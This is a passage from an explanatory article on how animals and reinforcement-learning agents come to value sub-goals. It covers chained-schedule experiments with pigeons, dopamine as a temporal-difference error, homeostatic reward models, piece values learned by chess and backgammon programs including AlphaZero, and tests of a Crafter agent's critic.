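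The procedure itself may explain much of this limit. Suppose the metronome starts with a value of 1 and the dog learns by the forager's rule, with a step size of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9. The first pairing raises the square's value to 0.45, but it also lowers the metronome's to 0.5 because no food comes. Further pairings cannot raise the square's value above 0.45 because the metronome's keeps falling. If the experimenter now pairs a third cue with the square, the new cue's value peaks at about 0.20 for the same reason. Each added cue reaches less than half the peak value of the one before it, even though the learning rule doesn't limit how many cues can be chained.

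### Chains that end in food

Chain schedules avoid this problem because food still comes at the end. A pigeon pecks a lit key, and when it meets the requirement for one stage, the key changes colour and the next stage begins. The pigeon gets food only after completing the last stage.

*Contingency and Stimulus Change in Chained Schedules of Reinforcement* (1980) tested whether a colour change reinforces pecking. In the three-stage chain, the first peck after a fixed time started the next stage. In a comparison schedule, the colours came in the same order, but pecking had no effect until the last stage. The pigeons pecked faster in the middle stage of the chain, where pecking produced the colour that preceded food, than in the middle stage of the comparison schedule. When all three stages had the same colour, this difference disappeared. The last colour therefore reinforced the pecks that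 produced it.

Bell and Williams (2013), in *Conditioned reinforcement in chain schedules when time to reinforcement is held constant*, found an effect one link further back. Their pigeons worked through one of two three-stage chains, which differed from the middle stage onward. In some phases, one chain always ended in food and the other never did, so the pigeons could tell from the middle colour which outcome was coming. Although the overall probability of food had not changed, pecking in the first stage was faster in these phases, reinforced by a signal two links from food. Three of the four birds pecked faster in the first stage than in the last.

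A simple TD critic does not fully explain the result. The good colour raises the prediction, but the bad colour lowers it by as much, so the first stage has the same average value whether or not the colours are informative. One possible explanation for the faster pecking is that good news strengthens pecking more than equally bad news weakens it.

When Lewis Gollub trained pigeons on longer chains, with five one-minute stages, in 1958, they largely stopped pecking in the earliest stages. Pigeons kept pecking through a similar sequence in which the key stayed one colour, so delay alone cannot be the reason. Shared features may explain the difference. A single colour is present both at the start and just before food, so the critic gives it one intermediate value. With five colours the critic can distinguish the stages, and the first colour reliably means that food is still minutes away. If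 predicted value falls by 1% for each second of delay, the first colour is worth about 5% as much as food and the last about 55%.

The evidence for food therefore supports learned rewards at two links, but at five links behaviour in the early stages is weak. These results are for particular procedures and do not establish a fixed limit for any species.

### How the links are stored

An animal could work for an early signal because it looks ahead to food, or because the signal has its own stored value. *Stimulus devaluation and extinction of chain schedule performance* (1995) helps separate these explanations. Pigeons learned two three-stage chains with different final colours. The experimenters then presented the final colours alone, still giving food after one but not the other. When the pigeons returned to the full chains, now without food, first-stage pecking faded in the same way in both.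 A pigeon that looked ahead to the devalued ending should have pecked less in that chain from the start.

In the forager's table, spoiled food likewise had no immediate effect on the value of seeing a stick. But TD learning would predict a difference later in the test, once the pigeons had experienced the devalued ending and the drop in value had begun to spread to earlier steps. Ross Rizley and Robert Rescorla had reported a similar independence in 1972. Their rats learned to fear one cue, then a second cue that predicted the first. When the experimenters extinguished fear of the first cue, the rats still feared the second.

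Psychologists also disagree about whether a learned reward strengthens behaviour or only guides it. One test is to feed the animals before a session and see how much their responding drops. Thrailkill describes a 1981 experiment by John Nevin and colleagues in which this kind of disruption reduced pecking more in the first stage of a two-stage chain than in the last. More food at the end of the chain made both stages harder to disrupt. One would expect both results if value passes back from the food and weakens on the way.

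A 2005 experiment by Timothy Shahan and Christopher Podlesnik suggests the opposite. Pigeons could peck a separate key to find out whether food was available. They pecked it faster when it gave this information about every 15 seconds than about every 60 seconds, but feeding them beforehand disrupted both rates of pecking equally. In Thrailkill's own experiment, pigeons earned tokens on a touchscreen at two different rates. Higher token rates had inconsistent effects on how fast the birds pecked but made their pecking slightly more resistant to disruption, which Thrailkill considers weak support for the idea that tokens strengthen behaviour.

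### What happens when food stops

Learned rewards can keep behaviour going for a while after food stops. In 1938 B. R. Bugelski trained rats to press a lever that produced a click and then food. After the food stopped, rats that still heard the click pressed more than rats that did not, though the effect did not last. Bugelski called the click's effect "sub-goal reinforcement".

In a trial that Thrailkill cites, 58.6% of cocaine-dependent patients who earned vouchers for drug-free urine samples were abstinent after a 12-month programme, compared with 25.7% of those who received standard counselling. But the gains from token programmes for people also commonly shrink once the rewards stop. Extinction could explain this, although patients with addiction have other reasons to relapse. A programme's success doesn't identify its mechanism either, as *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* notes about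 a classroom token game designed to produce prediction errors. Pupils became more engaged, but nobody measured their prediction errors.

Exploration is a primary reward and motivates animals even without food. Singh and colleagues review findings that hungry rats sometimes chose to explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and that rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places. Monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. An animal can also learn to value a cue that predicts a chance to explore, which makes the cue a secondary reward.

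### Dopamine as a TD error

The behavioural experiments show that learned signals can reinforce actions, and brain recordings suggest how. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared TD learning with the activity of midbrain neurons that release dopamine. When a monkey received an unexpected drop of juice, these neurons fired in a burst. After the monkey had learned that a cue predicted the juice, the neurons responded to the cue instead of the juice. If the juice did not arrive, their firing rate fell below normal at the moment the juice was due.

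A TD error follows the same pattern. It is positive at the unexpected cue, zero at the expected juice and negative when the juice is missing. The simplest form of TD learning also predicts that the burst will move gradually from the juice back to the cue. Early recordings showed little sign of this, but in 2022 Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues reported a gradual shift in mice.

Recordings cannot show that the bursts cause learning, so in 2020 Etienne Maes, Melissa Sharpe and colleagues tested this with second-order conditioning. They first taught rats that one cue predicted food. They then presented a new cue before the old one, without food, and used light to silence dopamine neurons at the start of the old cue. This prevented the rats from learning about the new cue.

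The burst could still carry either the prediction of food or the error, meaning the change in that prediction. The team separated these with blocking, in which an animal learns little about a cue if another cue already predicts the reward. If silencing the burst had removed the old cue's prediction of food, that cue should no longer have blocked learning about a new cue presented with it. It still did, so the burst behaved like an error that trains whatever came before it. This is direct causal evidence for bootstrapping at two links.

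Artificial dopamine bursts can also create a learned reward. In 2018 Benjamin Saunders and colleagues paired a cue with direct stimulation of rats' dopamine neurons, without giving any food. When they stimulated the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region, the rats came to approach the cue and pressed a lever to turn it on.

Sharpe and colleagues got a different result in 2020 when they triggered dopamine bursts in rats that were learning which cues and rewards followed one another. The earlier cues did not acquire value of their own, but the rats learned what came next, as an animal would if it were building a model of events. Dopamine may therefore train more than a single value, which makes it harder to treat the whole signal as the error of one critic.

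### Learning backwards from rewards

In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Mohan Namboodiri and colleagues proposed a rival account, in which animals look back from a reward and learn which events came before it more often than chance would explain. In this account, dopamine marks an event whose causes are worth learning. A cue that reliably precedes food can itself become such an event, so animals could also learn chains of cues without TD errors.

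Jeong and colleagues tested the two theories by giving mice drops of sugar water at random times. Standard TD learning predicts that the dopamine response to each drop will stay level or shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that setting. Instead, the response grew with experience, as the retrospective theory predicted.

In 2025 Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues published evidence for TD learning. Mice learned that an odour predicted a reward and then began to receive extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less in response to the odour, and their dopamine response to it fell. When a different odour came before each extra reward, neither the licking nor the dopamine response changed. A TD model explained this difference, provided it also assigned a value to the wait between trials, but the retrospective model did not.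 In the TD model, extra rewards without warning make the wait more valuable, so the original odour raises the expected value by less. When another odour predicts the extra rewards, the model assigns most of their value to that odour rather than to the wait.

A 2026 study by Dennis Burke, Namboodiri and colleagues supports the retrospective account on a different question, the speed of learning. Mice whose rewards came ten times further apart than another group's needed about a tenth as many trials to learn, so both groups learned about the same amount in the same time. A TD learner with a fixed step size per trial would not show this pattern. Letting the step size grow with the time between rewards could account for it, but would add an assumption to the basic rule.

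The dispute remains open. Qian and colleagues' results are hard to explain unless predictions include the value of waiting, and the forager's update rule, as it stands, does not easily account for Burke and colleagues' results. Both sides agree that cues can become learned rewards, so the existence of secondary reinforcement does not depend on which theory is right.

### When needs change

Simple value learning has more trouble with sudden changes in need. Wolfe later gave the chimpanzees coloured chips. A white chip bought one grape, a blue chip two grapes, a red chip a drink of water and a yellow chip a ride home. Natural History reports that thirsty animals chose red chips over white and blue ones. A chimpanzee named Bula was buying grapes when Wolfe put a white rat beside her. She grabbed a yellow chip and used it to leave.

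A critic can handle familiar needs by including hunger and thirst among its inputs, as the forager's critic did with its combined feature. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, go further and make the reward itself depend on the body. Each regulated quantity, such as blood sugar or temperature, has an ideal level called a setpoint. The animal's drive, D, measures how far its body is from these setpoints:

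D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of each quantity and hᵢ* is its setpoint, while n and m control how sharply drive grows with distance from the setpoints. The reward for an outcome is how much it reduces drive. Suppose n is 4, m is 2 and only water is out of balance, so that drive is the square of the shortage. For an animal three units short, one unit of water reduces drive from 9 to 4, a reward of 5. For an animal one unit short, the same drink is worth 1. At the setpoint it is worth −1, because it pushes the water level past the ideal.

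This reward pays for a change in the animal's condition, much as the potential-based rewards of the forager example did. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, with discounting, the behaviour that collects the most reward is also the behaviour that keeps total discounted drive lowest. In discrete steps the reason is visible from the sum:

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

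The animal cannot change its starting drive, D₀, so it does best by keeping every later D small. Without discounting, the intermediate terms would cancel and only the starting and final drives would matter. An animal that nearly starved along the way would then earn as much total reward as one that stayed healthy, provided both ended in the same state.

The model also explains why animals act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin describe experiments in which a cue preceded daily injections of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The temperature drop became smaller over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned a response that countered the expected cooling.

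A need that an animal has never felt is a harder test, because the animal has had no chance to learn values for that state. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that when a lever appeared, they would get a squirt of intensely salty water in the mouth, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats short of salt for the first time. The next time the lever appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, though they had not yet tasted salt in their new condition.

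A critic that had stored only "this lever is bad" would need new experience to reverse that value. The result makes sense if the rats had learned that the lever predicts salt and valued the salt according to their current need. A model can do this by keeping separate predictions for each resource:

V = (need for food × predicted food) + (need for water × predicted water) + (need for salt × predicted salt)

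If the lever predicts one unit of salt and the weight on salt changes from −1 to +1, the lever's value changes from −1 to +1 without any new learning about the lever. In this case, the body supplies the weights.

Other models give each need its own learner. In 2023 Zack Dulberg and colleagues compared an agent with a single learner, trained on the combined reward from several bodily needs, with an agent that had a separate learner for each need. Each separate learner predicted the reward from its own need, and together they chose the action. The agent with separate learners explored more effectively and adapted better when the environment changed. Such an agent learns what leads to water separately from what leads to food, so it can reuse what it knows about water whenever thirst returns.

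## Board games: learning what pieces are worth from wins and losses

Researchers have to infer an animal's learned values from pecking rates or dopamine, but they can read a game-playing program's values directly. Chess is a good test of whether sub-goals can emerge from a single reward, because the only reward is the result and players already agree on what the pieces are worth. Beginners learn that a pawn is worth 1, a knight or a bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, but these numbers aren't in the rules. A program that arrives at similar numbers from only wins, losses and draws has found sub-goals that people recognise. Samuel's checkers program could not provide this test because he had fixed the weight on pieces by hand.

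### Piece values from self-play

Don Beal and Martin Smith, at Queen Mary and Westfield College in London, ran the test in the 1990s. Beal and Smith (1997) published the first results, and Smith's *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains* (1999) described the experiments in full. Their program had the rules of chess and five adjustable weights, one for each type of piece except the king, all starting at 1. In the main experiment, it looked four moves ahead, two by each side, and assumed that both would choose their best moves. It scored the resulting positions by adding the weights of its own pieces and subtracting those of its opponent's. When several moves scored equally, it chose among them at random, which kept the games varied.

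The program converted each score into a predicted probability of winning:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−score))

When every weight is 1, the predicted probability of winning is 0.73 whether a side is a queen ahead or a pawn ahead. But a side with an extra queen tends to win more pieces and then the game, so later predictions rise, and the positive TD errors increase the queen's weight. An extra pawn often brings no further advantage, so its weight falls. In one run, the pawn's weight ended at 0.60 and the queen's at 6.61, which correspond to winning probabilities of 0.65 and 0.999.

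Only the ratios between the weights affect which move the program chooses, so Smith divided every weight by the pawn's. The table shows averages over five runs at each search depth, along with the learned values' score in 2,000 games against the textbook values.

| | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen | Score against textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 | |
| Learned, 3 moves ahead | 1 | 1.75 | 2.31 | 3.88 | 8.08 | 60% |
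| Learned, 4 moves ahead | 1 | 2.72 | 3.38 | 4.97 | 11.49 | 59% |
| Learned, 5 moves ahead | 1 | 2.14 | 2.49 | 4.06 | 8.11 | 63% |
| Learned, 6 moves ahead | 1 | 2.91 | 3.49 | 5.08 | 10.68 | 62% |

The program judged positions by material alone, while human players combine the textbook values with other considerations, so these scores do not show that the textbook is wrong. The results show that a piece has no single correct value. The program that looked four moves ahead learned a value of 2.7 pawns for a knight, and the one that looked five ahead learned 2.1, yet each set of values beat the textbook values when both sides searched to the depth at which that set was learned. Smith's explanation is that stopping the search after an odd or even number of moves biases the score toward one side.

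A piece's value also depends on how well the program plays, because an extra queen predicts victory only for a player who can use it. When the program chose its moves entirely at random, it learned nothing useful from 10,000 games. Versions with very little look-ahead learned slowly and erratically, and Smith concluded from sample games that the side with an advantage often failed to win.

Smith then applied the method to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess whose experts prefer not to give the pieces numerical values. The learned values scored 55% against those of a program that had won the computer shogi world championship. In shogi, promoted pawns, lances, knights and silvers move in the same way, but promoted pawns had the highest learned value of the four. One reason Smith suggests is that a captured piece joins the other side in its unpromoted form, so losing a promoted pawn gives the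 opponent only a pawn. Promotions were rare, however, so these estimates may not have settled.

### Learning from good and bad predictions

Smith's program relied only partly on bootstrapping. It used TD(λ), a version of TD learning in which a setting λ between 0 and 1 controls how much each error changes earlier predictions. At 0, each prediction moves toward the next one, and at 1 it moves toward the final result. In between, an error that occurs k moves later counts λᵏ times as much as an immediate one. Smith set λ to 0.95, so an error 14 moves later still counted about half as much.

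Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver used a setting of 0.7 in *KnightCap*, which halves the effect after about two moves. Their chess program started with values of 1 for a pawn, 4 for a knight or bishop, 6 for a rook and 12 for a queen, so it did not learn piece values from scratch. Every other feature started at zero. From games on an internet chess server, the program then learned weights for positional features, such as a bonus for castling and a penalty for having two pawns on the same file. Its rating rose from 1650 to 2150, about the level of a human master, in 308 games over three days.

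When KnightCap started with every weight equal to a pawn's, its rating rose only from about 1250 to 1550 in more than 1,000 games. Baxter and colleagues add in the journal version that this was the best of three attempts. They suggest setting λ to 1 at first in such cases, so that the program learns from game results until its own predictions are good enough to learn from.

Bootstrapping can also credit a program for its opponent's mistakes. KnightCap's predicted outcome could jump because the opponent had blundered, and reinforcing such jumps would have trained it to rate positions as if opponents would blunder. Baxter and colleagues therefore set positive TD errors to zero unless KnightCap had predicted the opponent's move.

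### Backgammon and the value of context

Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, had already shown that TD learning could train a neural network to play at a high level. In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers around a track of 24 points. A player can land on an opponent's lone checker and send it back to the start, but can't land on a point where the opponent has two or more checkers.

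*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a backgammon network that estimated each side's chances of an ordinary win and of a win at double stakes. The network started with random weights, chose moves for both sides, and adjusted each estimate toward the next one and the last estimate toward the actual result. Its early games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between people, but the dice and the rules about moving forward ensured that they eventually ended.

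In the first few thousand games, a network whose only input was the number of checkers on each point learned to hit lone enemy checkers, avoid leaving its own exposed and build blocking points. Tesauro notes that a sum of separate contributions from the board features can express all three tactics. After tens of thousands of games, the network also learned values that depend on context. For example, holding the 7 point, just outside a player's home area, is useful early on as a block and a landing place, but becomes a liability once the player's other checkers are home. The forager's critic needed a combined feature because its values also depended on context.

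After 200,000 games, the best of these networks played about as well as Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on expert games. The network's hidden units had formed weight patterns that roughly matched features a human designer might choose. Later versions of TD-Gammon also received Neurogammon's hand-designed features, so their strength did not come from wins and losses alone. One of them lost a 40-game session to former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

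TD-Gammon also changed what people aimed for. For about 30 years, experts had played certain opening rolls by moving a lone checker to their 5 point, risking a hit for the chance to build a strong position there. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis in which the program rated separating the two rearmost checkers higher. Some top players tried this successfully in tournaments, and the older move almost disappeared.

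TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, and choosing between good moves can require finer distinctions than that. It still played well because the moves available on a turn lead to similar positions, and its estimates for those positions were off by similar amounts. A critic can therefore guide an agent toward useful conditions even when its absolute predictions are poor.

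### Finding chess concepts inside AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and became stronger than any program with hand-written evaluation. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it played 100 games against Stockfish, then a leading chess program, without losing any. For each position, AlphaZero's neural network predicts the result of the game, called the value, and gives a probability for each possible move. A search uses both to examine likely continuations and choose a move.

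The network has no labelled weight for a knight, so what it has learned is harder to determine than Smith's five numbers. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained the network for a million steps and examined copies saved during training. They defined a concept as any quantity that ordinary code can compute from a position, such as whether a player has both bishops. Many of their concepts came from Stockfish's evaluation function, and they wrote another 116 themselves.

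To look for a concept, the researchers used a probe, a simple formula that estimates the concept from the network's internal activity. They ran up to 100,000 positions from human games through the network, recorded the 16,384 numbers that one layer produced for each, and fitted a weighted sum of those numbers to the concept. They penalised large weights so that the probe could use only a small part of the layer. They then tested the probe on new positions, and repeated the process for each layer of each saved copy of the network. As controls, they ran probes on the raw board and on random targets.

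Many concepts became much easier to read out at around 32,000 training steps. By 64,000 steps, a probe could account for more than three-quarters of the variation in Stockfish's overall score, although AlphaZero had never been given that score. The pattern was very similar in a second training run. Move preferences were less consistent between runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, two of four networks gave about 90% probability to one defence, while the other two mostly chose another. This suggests that the game does more to determine which conditions are worth seeking than how to reach them.

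A probe can show that information about material is present without showing that it affects the prediction. McGrath and colleagues therefore also fitted a formula to the network's value output:

v ≈ tanh(w₁ × pawns + w₂ × knights + w₃ × bishops + w₄ × rooks + w₅ × queens + b)

Each piece name stands for the difference between the two sides' counts, b is a constant, and tanh keeps the result between −1 (certain loss) and 1 (certain win). After 128,000 steps, the weights were close to the conventional piece values. In a similar fit with broader concepts, material began to predict the network's value estimate at 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) did so from 32,000 steps, and control of space came later and had a smaller weight. Standard opening moves became common between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps, after the network had learned most of what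 it would about basic material.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, reached similar conclusions before he saw the measurements, by studying matches between copies of the network saved at different stages of training. He thought the copy from 16,000 steps lost because it misjudged exchanges of pieces, while the copy from 32,000 steps had a solid grasp of what pieces are worth. In his view, the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in understanding king safety.

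These results are correlations. In human games, the side with more pieces has often played better in other ways too, so the fitted weight for a rook may include some of those advantages. McGrath and colleagues also warn that a probe may detect something that accompanies a concept rather than the concept itself. Changing the network's internal activity and watching its moves would be a stronger test, but related concepts are hard to change separately. For example, if a queen shields its king from attack, moving the queen changes both whether it can be captured and whether the king is in check.

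More recent work has found chess concepts in other networks. *Playing Dumb* (November 2026) tests for 172 of them in Maia-2, a network that imitates human players at different skill levels. It reports that in 93.6% of positions from a set built around blunders, at least one of these concepts marked something that Maia-2 got wrong when predicting low-skill play and right when predicting high-skill play. Maia-2 learned from human moves, so finding a concept in a network does not show that a reward for winning put it there. AlphaZero provides stronger evidence because it trained without human games.

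Some of AlphaZero's concepts are unfamiliar to human players. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) identified patterns in its play that were absent from human games, checked that another program could learn them, and asked four leading grandmasters to study examples. If another program can learn a pattern, that is a step toward showing that the pattern can be reused, but AlphaZero might still have no separate goal of producing it.

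### Why AlphaZero gives up material

AlphaZero often sacrifices pieces, as Sutton noted. A player who valued pieces for their own sake would avoid this even when it helped to win. Suppose the network predicts a value of 0.2 for the position reached by keeping a rook and 0.5 for the one reached by giving it up for an attack. The search will favour the sacrifice because its predicted value is higher, even if having a rook usually raises the network's predictions.

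The fitted weight of about five pawns for a rook is therefore an average over many positions, like the additive forager's single weight for food. A formula that only adds up pieces can never favour giving one away for no material in return. AlphaZero's full network can favour such a sacrifice because it also accounts for where the other pieces stand and how exposed the kings are.

Kramnik's comparisons show that the network had to learn when to sacrifice material. The copy from 32,000 training steps sometimes underestimated the attacks and long-term sacrifices of the copy from 64,000 steps. But the 128,000-step copy sometimes accepted the 64,000-step copy's sacrifices, defended successfully and won with the extra material. Being willing to sacrifice helped only to the extent that the network's predictions were accurate.

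Material is therefore a sub-goal in two of the four senses. It raises the predicted return, and AlphaZero tries to gain it for that reason. The sacrifices are evidence that material has not become a goal in its own right, but they are not a complete test, because material still helps to win most chess games. A fuller test would change the reward, for example by continuing to train the network on a variant in which the first player to lose every piece wins. Material should then lose its positive value.

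Persistence might also come from a conflict within the network. Leela Chess Zero is an open project modelled on AlphaZero, and *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes earlier evidence that its network learned to look ahead to later moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors, the network's preferences for certain moves, can override this look-ahead. A move chosen this way would be more like a habit than a separate goal, because the network might keep choosing it without aiming for any particular outcome.

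### Whether AlphaZero used TD learning

In the interview with Patel, Sutton said that DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo waited for final outcomes, "But AlphaZero used TD." The published method does not support this as a description of how AlphaZero learned values. Silver and colleagues trained the value v of each position to reduce the squared error

(z − v)²

where z is the result of the whole game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This is Monte Carlo learning, since the target contains no later prediction.

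Piece values can emerge without bootstrapping because many positions share the same features. Suppose a player who is a rook ahead wins from 90 of 100 otherwise similar positions, draws from 6 and loses from 4. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average result, 0.86. Each result trains the predictions for positions throughout the game, so value doesn't have to pass backward from checkmate to the rook one step at a time.

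AlphaZero's predictions did affect its learning through the search. During a search, the program averages the network's values for the positions it reaches, and examines promising moves more often. It then trains the network's move probabilities to match how often the search examined each move. If winning a rook leads to higher predictions, the network becomes more likely to choose the move that wins it, even when the game is far from over. In Sutton's account, a rising prediction also reinforces a move, but through a TD error instead of a search.

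The network's predictions could also affect the results of games. In 80% of the games in McGrath and colleagues' training runs, a player could resign once the network's expected score fell to 5% or less. The training target for a resigned game was still its final result, but that result depended on the network's own judgement that the game was lost.

Learned sub-goals of this kind therefore need a prediction of the outcome, and bootstrapping is one way to train it. The choice of method still matters, because if the prediction is trained on final results, a late blunder distorts the target, just as the leopard did for the forager. AlphaZero could average out such accidents because it trained on almost 2.9 billion positions, counting repeats (700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each). A robot or an animal can't collect that much experience.

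DeepMind's later programs used both methods. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), MuZero, which learns its own model of how a game works, also used final results for board games. For Atari video games, where players score throughout the game, it used the rewards from the next few steps plus a later value estimate. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) then replaced the final result in Go with the network's own predictions from about 25 moves later. This allowed training on fewer games and reduced overfitting, in which the network fits its training games too closely to judge new positions well.

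## A survival game: what a trained agent's value function knows about food and water

Chess has no equivalent of hunger, so we cannot use AlphaZero to test whether an agent learns that food matters most when it is starving. The survival game Crafter is better suited to this question. Hafner (2021) introduced it in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* as a simplified, two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The player forages, builds tools and avoids monsters in a landscape that is new in every episode. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent to play Crafter, then added or removed water, cows and tools in its observations and recorded how its predicted value changed.

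### What the game rewards

The player has levels of health, food, water and energy, each with a maximum of nine. Food, water and energy run down, and the player restores them by eating cows or ripe plants, drinking from lakes and sleeping. Health recovers slowly while all three are above zero and falls once any of them runs out. Monsters also reduce health, and the player dies when it reaches zero. In the code that Hafner (2021) published with the game, a player who is awake loses a unit of water every 21 steps and, once the water is gone, a point of health every 16 steps. A player who starts with full levels and never drinks therefore dies after about 340 steps, unless something else kills the player first.

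The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements in an episode. These include collecting wood, drinking water, eating a cow, making an iron pickaxe and mining a diamond. It also gains 0.1 for each point of health it recovers and loses 0.1 for each point it loses, but it earns nothing just for staying alive.

Crafter does not have a single reward. Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires iron, coal, wood, a table and a furnace, but the game rewards most of these stages directly. An agent that makes pickaxes is therefore weak evidence that sub-goals can emerge. Eating and drinking are more informative because they earn no direct reward after the first time. A second drink leads to reward only by protecting the agent's health and keeping it alive to collect other rewards.

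Naderi and colleagues used Craftax-Classic, a fast rewrite of the game. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built it for large experiments and describe it in *Craftax*. At each step the agent receives 1,345 numbers that describe the 63 squares around it, its four levels, and the materials and tools it carries. It has no memory of earlier steps. Naderi and colleagues trained it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common method that trains a policy and a critic together, and studied the version saved after 10 billion steps. A person playing five steps a second, roughly the speed at which Matthews and colleagues played, would need more than 60 years to play that many.

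The discount factor was 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away is weighted at 37% and one 300 steps away at 5%. Naderi and colleagues set λ, which controls how much training relies on bootstrapping, to 0.8. In the usual form of PPO, these settings mean that the effect of a prediction error on earlier predictions halves with about every three steps back in time. When the agent is 30 steps from a lake, the water can therefore affect the current value estimate almost entirely through the critic's predictions for the steps in between.

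### Changing one thing at a time

The researchers froze the trained critic and collected 10,000 new episodes. They took observations from these episodes and changed only one or two features in each. They used the game's rules to determine which version should have the highest value, then counted how often the critic's estimates matched the expected order.

The diamond test used 3,483 observations from just before the agent mined its first diamond of the episode. Each had four versions, with or without the diamond and with or without the iron pickaxe. The test excluded observations in which the agent carried enough material to make another pickaxe. The version with both diamond and pickaxe had the highest value in 95.61% of cases, compared with the 25% that a random ranking would give. In the same test for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, the version with both had the highest value in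 87.67% of 6,567 observations. In a third test, the critic gave a ripe plant a higher value than an unripe one in 99.31% of 1,883 observations, by an average of 0.65.

The diamond and iron results are consistent with a combined feature like the one the forager's critic needed for hunger and food, but they don't establish it. A critic that simply adds a bonus for diamonds to a bonus for pickaxes would also give the highest value to the version with both. The test can rule out such a critic only if the pickaxe on its own lowers the estimate, which is plausible because a fuller inventory generally lowered this critic's estimates. A direct test would check whether the pickaxe increases the value of the diamond.

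All three tests also use moments when the reward is one action away. A critic can learn the value of such moments directly from the reward, without bootstrapping. The tests therefore show that the critic detects when a reward is available, but not that it has passed value back through several steps.

### Water and cows

The tests for water and food are stricter because they compare differences in value. For an agent with health h and water level r, the extra value of visible water is:

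Δ(h, r) = V(h, r, water in view) − V(h, r, water removed)

Naderi and colleagues calculated this difference with health at 2 or 9 and water at 0 or 9. An additive critic would give the same difference in all four cases. If the critic has learned what water is for, the difference should be largest when both health and water are low. They ran the same test for cows, with the agent's food level in place of its water level.

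Each observation came from five steps before the agent drank or ate, with at most one per episode. This gave 9,473 observations for water and 9,692 for cows. The table shows how often the extra value at health 2 and level 0 met each condition.

| Extra value at health 2 and level 0 | Water | Cow |
|---|---|---|
| Is positive | 94.46% | 99.49% |
| Exceeds the extra value at health 2 and level 9 | 98.47% | 99.82% |
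| Exceeds the extra value at health 9 and level 0 | 85.63% | 83.53% |
| Is positive and the largest of the four | 82.25% | 83.24% |

The second row shows that the critic combines what is in view with what the agent needs. A visible cow adds more to the estimate when the agent has no food than when it is full, a difference that the forager's additive critic could not represent. The third row concerns urgency. In Hafner's code, an agent with no water and two points of health has between 32 and 57 steps to live unless it drinks, while one with full health has at least 144, which may be enough to find another lake.

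The water test has one flaw, which is that the researchers replaced the water with grass, where zombies live. More grass might lower the estimate by adding danger, particularly when health is low. This could contribute to the result in the third row, but it does not easily explain why the water level matters so much in the second. The cow test gave similar results and avoids this problem, because the researchers removed the cow without changing the landscape.

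The confidence interval for the main water result, 81.48% to 83.01%, reflects only the uncertainty from sampling episodes, all of which came from a single trained agent. Another training run could produce a critic that assigns values differently, much as separate AlphaZero training runs produced networks that played different defences to the same opening.

### Survival or the reward for a first drink?

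Water could have a high value simply because the first drink earns a reward of 1, ten times as much as a point of health. This is a serious concern because Naderi and colleagues took the first suitable moment in each episode, when the agent may not yet have collected the reward for drinking or for eating a cow. The positive differences in the first row of the table are therefore weak evidence that the critic's estimates reflect water's role in survival.

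The effect of the water level is better evidence, but it has a similar problem. The agent has no memory, so the critic has no record of whether the agent has already drunk in this episode and may use the water level as a clue. A level of zero might mean that the agent has not yet found a lake and that the reward for a first drink is still available.

The interaction with health is harder to explain by the first-drink reward, which is 1 whether the agent's health is 2 or 9. If water were valuable only for that reward, changing the agent's health should make little difference. In about 85% of cases, however, water added more value at low health. The reward could still play a part, since an agent close to death may not reach another lake in time to collect it. But even then, the critic's estimate reflects that low health leaves less time to find water.

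To separate the two explanations, researchers could remove the rewards for eating and drinking for the first time, train a new agent and repeat the tests. If a visible cow still added the most value when the agent was starving and weak, that value would have to come from food's effect on health and survival.

These tests also measure only the critic. In PPO the critic guides the policy during training, but the trained policy chooses actions without using it. The agent drank and ate a cow in almost every episode, which is consistent with steering toward food and water. To show that need drives this behaviour, researchers would have to change the agent's food or water level and see whether the agent changes direction.

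*VRAIL* (Kim, Jang and Han, 2025) uses a simpler task that avoids the problem of a separate reward for the intermediate step. In the game Taxi, the agent drives around a small grid to pick up a passenger and deliver them to a destination. The agent gains 20 points for a delivery and loses 10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off. In the standard game, it also loses 1 point for every other step. Picking up the passenger, which is the intermediate step, earns no reward.

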